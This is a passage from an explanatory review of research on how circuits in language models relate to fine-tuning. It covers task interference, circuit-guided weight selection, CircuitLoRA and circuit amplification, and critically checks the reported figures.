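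In GPT-2 small, the heads important for question answering include about as many induction heads as a random selection would, while those important for sentiment classification include far fewer. On CoQA, the question-answering task, an overlap index of 16.7% means that 19 of the 24 induction heads are among the 109 important heads. Two random sets of these sizes would share 24 × 109/144 ≈ 18 of the model's 144 heads. On SST-2, the sentiment task, the sets share only 2 heads, compared with an expected 13.

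### Shared parts and performance on other tasks

Li and colleagues tested every fine-tuned model on the other datasets to see whether training on one task helps or harms another that uses the same edges. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 small, with performance relative to the model before fine-tuning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Shared edges among the top 400 | Change in performance |
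|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | 45% | +47% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | KDE4 (translation) | 42% | −71% |
| KDE4 (translation) | SST-2 (sentiment) | 42% | −7% |
| SQuAD (questions) | Yelp (sentiment) | 34% | −84% |
| CoQA (questions) | Yelp (sentiment) | 33% | −0.3% |

Training on one dataset improved performance on another dataset for the same task. Training on one kind of task generally lowered performance on other kinds, and Li and colleagues report that the drop was larger when the tasks shared more edges. The correlation they report is 0.5 for GPT-2 small and positive for the other three models.

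The 24 pairs of different tasks that they list for GPT-2 small do not support this. The correlation between shared edges and performance loss, calculated from those figures, is about −0.06. The eight pairs with the most shared edges lost 25% of their performance on average, and the other sixteen lost 33%. The same calculation gives 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B, so shared edges may be associated with interference in some models.

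Li and colleagues found more direct evidence by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B on one task again, this time freezing the parts of the model that the task shared with a second one. In all nine combinations they report, the model did 2% to 84% better on the second task than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

These percentages are relative to the performance left after ordinary fine-tuning. If a model kept only 10% of its original performance, a gain of 84% would bring it to about 18%. Freezing any large set of parts limits how much a model can change, so the experiment needs a comparison that freezes equally many random parts, to test whether freezing the shared ones in particular matters. The researchers also do not report how well the partly frozen models learned the new task. A model that learns less of the new task may forget less of the old one.

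### Training only the starting circuit

Chen and colleagues tested using a circuit to choose which weights to train. They traced a circuit for arithmetic in Mistral-7B, selected 800 weight matrices from it, about a fifth of those they analyzed, and froze the others during fine-tuning. As in most of their experiments, the model also trained on science questions. For comparison, they trained all the weights in a second copy of the model and only 800 randomly chosen matrices in a third, with the same split between attention and MLPs.

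Training 800 matrices gave better accuracy than training everything, but matrices from the circuit did no better than randomly chosen ones. The number of matrices made little difference. Across nine selection sizes from 500 to 4,000 matrices, arithmetic accuracy was 71–76% with matrices from the circuit and 72–75% with random ones. Chen and colleagues see an advantage for the circuit at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, but it is a few points at most, and at that size the selection covers nearly 80% of the matrices.

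They attribute the benefit to training fewer weights, which makes it easier for the model to learn arithmetic without getting worse at the science questions. They say the advantage is missing because the starting circuit leaves out parts that would have become important, such as the head with v = 0 in the example above. Freezing those parts forces the model to learn in some other way.

To test this, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model, traced the circuit in the result, and used that circuit to choose which parts to train. Accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions was substantially higher than with the starting circuit. So it matters which parts are trained, but the better choice came from a circuit that exists only after training. The experiment tests the explanation but isn't a practical method, because anyone who can run it already has a fine-tuned model. They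 also report this experiment only for arithmetic.

### Why the method seems to work for factual knowledge

Other researchers have reported that training selected parts of a model works much better than training random ones, usually for editing or removing facts. Chen and colleagues argue that these successes depend on the kind of task. Factual tasks rely heavily on MLPs, whose role in a circuit changes less during training than that of attention. In Mistral-7B, the circuits for two factual tasks included 41% and 56% of the model's MLP components, compared with 6% and 9% for induction and for reversing a list. If a circuit changes little during training, the starting circuit is still a good guide to the later one.

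They tested this with unlearning, which trains a model to lose a particular ability. They trained one copy to unlearn biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and another to unlearn induction.

| What the model had to unlearn | Weights trained | Wrong answers on that task | Right answers on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | all | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% |
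| Biology | starting circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | all | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | random selection | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | starting circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The starting circuit beats the random selection by 2 points on biology and 0.3 on induction, which is the predicted direction. But the difference is small, and induction leaves little room for improvement once the model gets 95% of the answers wrong. A larger set of factual and non-factual tasks with similar error rates would better test the explanation.

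The starting circuit might also help with unlearning for a simpler reason. The knowledge to be removed is already in the model, so a circuit traced beforehand can at least show where it is. When the model has to learn something new, that knowledge may not have a location yet. But this would apply to induction as much as to biology, so it cannot explain a difference between the two.

### Predicting the later circuit

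Three of the same researchers later obtained a more favourable result for the starting model. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, again fine-tuned Mistral-7B but scored its parts by attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate behind EAP. In one version, they trained only the 20% of individual weights with the highest scores. In the other, they used LoRA and gave the important matrices more capacity. The update that LoRA adds to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

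W′ = W + B · A

The rank is the number of columns in B. A higher rank adds trainable weights and allows a more complex change. The researchers varied the rank between 1 and 32, with an average of 8. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic.

| Basis for the selection | Individual weights | LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Starting model | 55.8% | 83.5% |
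| Model after a short trial run | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted fine-tuned model | 98.8% | 100% |

Selecting weights from the starting model beat random selection by 12 points, and by 7 points with LoRA. This contradicts the earlier result for arithmetic, but that experiment trained on two tasks together, selected whole matrices, and used a discovery method that trains a switch for each edge. A score based on gradients may also predict where gradient descent will make changes, as Chen and colleagues had suggested. On Boolean logic and a set of language-understanding tasks, selecting weights from the starting model came within a point of random selection.

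Training all the weights gave only 15.7% (top row of the table), far below what the model reached when only a random fifth of them were trained. The training settings evidently suited small updates better, so some of the gain from training any subset of the weights may come from limiting how much the model can change.

The predicted selection starts from a trial run on 1% of the data, for one epoch and at 1% of the normal learning rate. This changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ, which gives the direction of training. Chen, Zhu and Wang then estimate how important each part would be much further along in that direction:

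predicted effect ≈ E + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + K·Δθ)] · K·Δθ

E is the part's effect in the starting model, S is the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights, and K is how many times further training is assumed to go. The formula multiplies the average of the gradients at the two ends by the distance between them. Since nobody knows the right K in advance, the method averages the result over ten random values of K.

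The trial run did nearly as well as the full prediction on ordinary arithmetic with LoRA. On problems with more digits or more steps, selections from the starting model and the trial run became much worse, but the predicted selection did not. The starting model can therefore help predict where training will be useful, but the prediction requires its gradients on the new data as well as its existing circuit. The head with v = 0 has no effect at the start, but the gradient for v already shows that training could make the head useful.

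### CircuitLoRA

Wang, Hu and colleagues used a circuit to guide LoRA by a different route. They had found that edges changed more than nodes when they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic, and wanted to give more capacity to the layers with the largest edge changes. Their method, CircuitLoRA, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model once and trace its circuit before and after.
2. Calculate how much each edge's score changed and combine the changes by layer.
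3. Choose the five layers with the largest changes.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a higher LoRA rank in those five layers than in the other 19.

With ranks of 32 and 8, CircuitLoRA averaged 88.7% on nine arithmetic tasks. Standard LoRA at rank 16 averaged 86.3%, although it trained more weights (0.88% of the model's total, compared with 0.72%). The reported average gain of 2.46%, which is in percentage points, appears to come from this comparison. Much of it came from number sequences, where the gain was 8.8 points, compared with an average of 1.7 points on the other eight tasks. With ranks of 64 and 32, CircuitLoRA's average gain over LoRA at rank 32 was 1.2 points.

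The more informative comparison is with a version that gave the higher rank to five random layers and had the same number of trainable weights as CircuitLoRA. It averaged 84.8%, about 4 points lower, so the choice of layers seems to matter. But Wang, Hu and colleagues also set a separate learning rate for the chosen layers and adjusted it for each task. For number sequences, it was 0.0006 at rank 32, twice the rate for standard LoRA. They do not state whether they did the same for the random-layer version, so tuning may account for part of CircuitLoRA's advantage.

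CircuitLoRA shows that the places where a circuit changed in one training run are good places to add capacity in the next. It does not show that the starting circuit predicts where training is useful, because it needs the first run to choose those places. In the later comparison on Mistral-7B, Chen, Zhu and Wang found that CircuitLoRA reached 98.6% on arithmetic, slightly below their own best method.

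Circuits for simpler tasks can sometimes replace the first run on the target task. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this on problems that combine subtraction with multiplication, such as (61 − 45) × 45. Choosing layers from the task's own circuit gave 67.2%. Choosing them from the addition-subtraction and multiplication-division circuits combined gave 65.5%. Random layers gave 62.3%, and standard LoRA at rank 16 gave 61.1%. Using the simpler circuits saves work only if someone has already trained models and traced circuits for those tasks.

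### Targeted updates to a circuit

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to turn the findings about strengthened circuits into a training method. Prakash also led the entity-tracking study. The researchers tried to find the circuit for mathematical word problems in four instruction-tuned models and strengthen it directly.

A solution to a word problem has many steps, so the researchers first had to find the token where it goes wrong. They generated a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, one by always taking the most likely next token and the other by random sampling. They then gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and had it finish each one by always taking the most likely next token. The decisive token was the one at which the final answer switched between right and wrong.

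Next, they looked for components that favour the right token at that point. They gave every component a switch m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its output by 1 + m, and trained the switches to minimise

loss = −(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λ · Σ m

The last term penalises using many switches, so a component stays on only if doubling its output helps. Finally, the researchers trained only these components to prefer the right token, for up to 50 updates. The table compares this method with training every component on the same decisive tokens and with LoRA on full solutions.

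| Model | Before | Selected components | All components | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

Training only the selected components produced nearly the whole improvement, which is good evidence that training can work through parts that already favour the right answer. But training the whole model on the same tokens did about as well, so the improvement over the original models comes mainly from the decisive tokens and the training objective. When the researchers instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed, the gains from training the selected components were smaller in all four models.

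The percentages also understate how much of the model is selected, because they count an attention head's whole query matrix as one component, the same as a single MLP neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, the selected 1.59% of components includes about 180 of the 208 query matrices. The selected components therefore contain several times more than 1.59% of the model's weights.

Training just the selected components helped preserve other abilities only with the simpler choice of tokens. With that choice, training every component of Gemma-2-9B lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by 4.0 points, while training the selected components lowered it by 0.4. With the decisive tokens, neither method lowered the score by more than 0.6 points on any of four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

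The study does not test its method against training an equally large random selection of components, which is the comparison it most needs given the results from Chen and colleagues. If random components with the same mix of query, key and value matrices and MLP neurons improved the models just as much, the study's good result would show only that a small update is enough, not that the method had found the right components to update.
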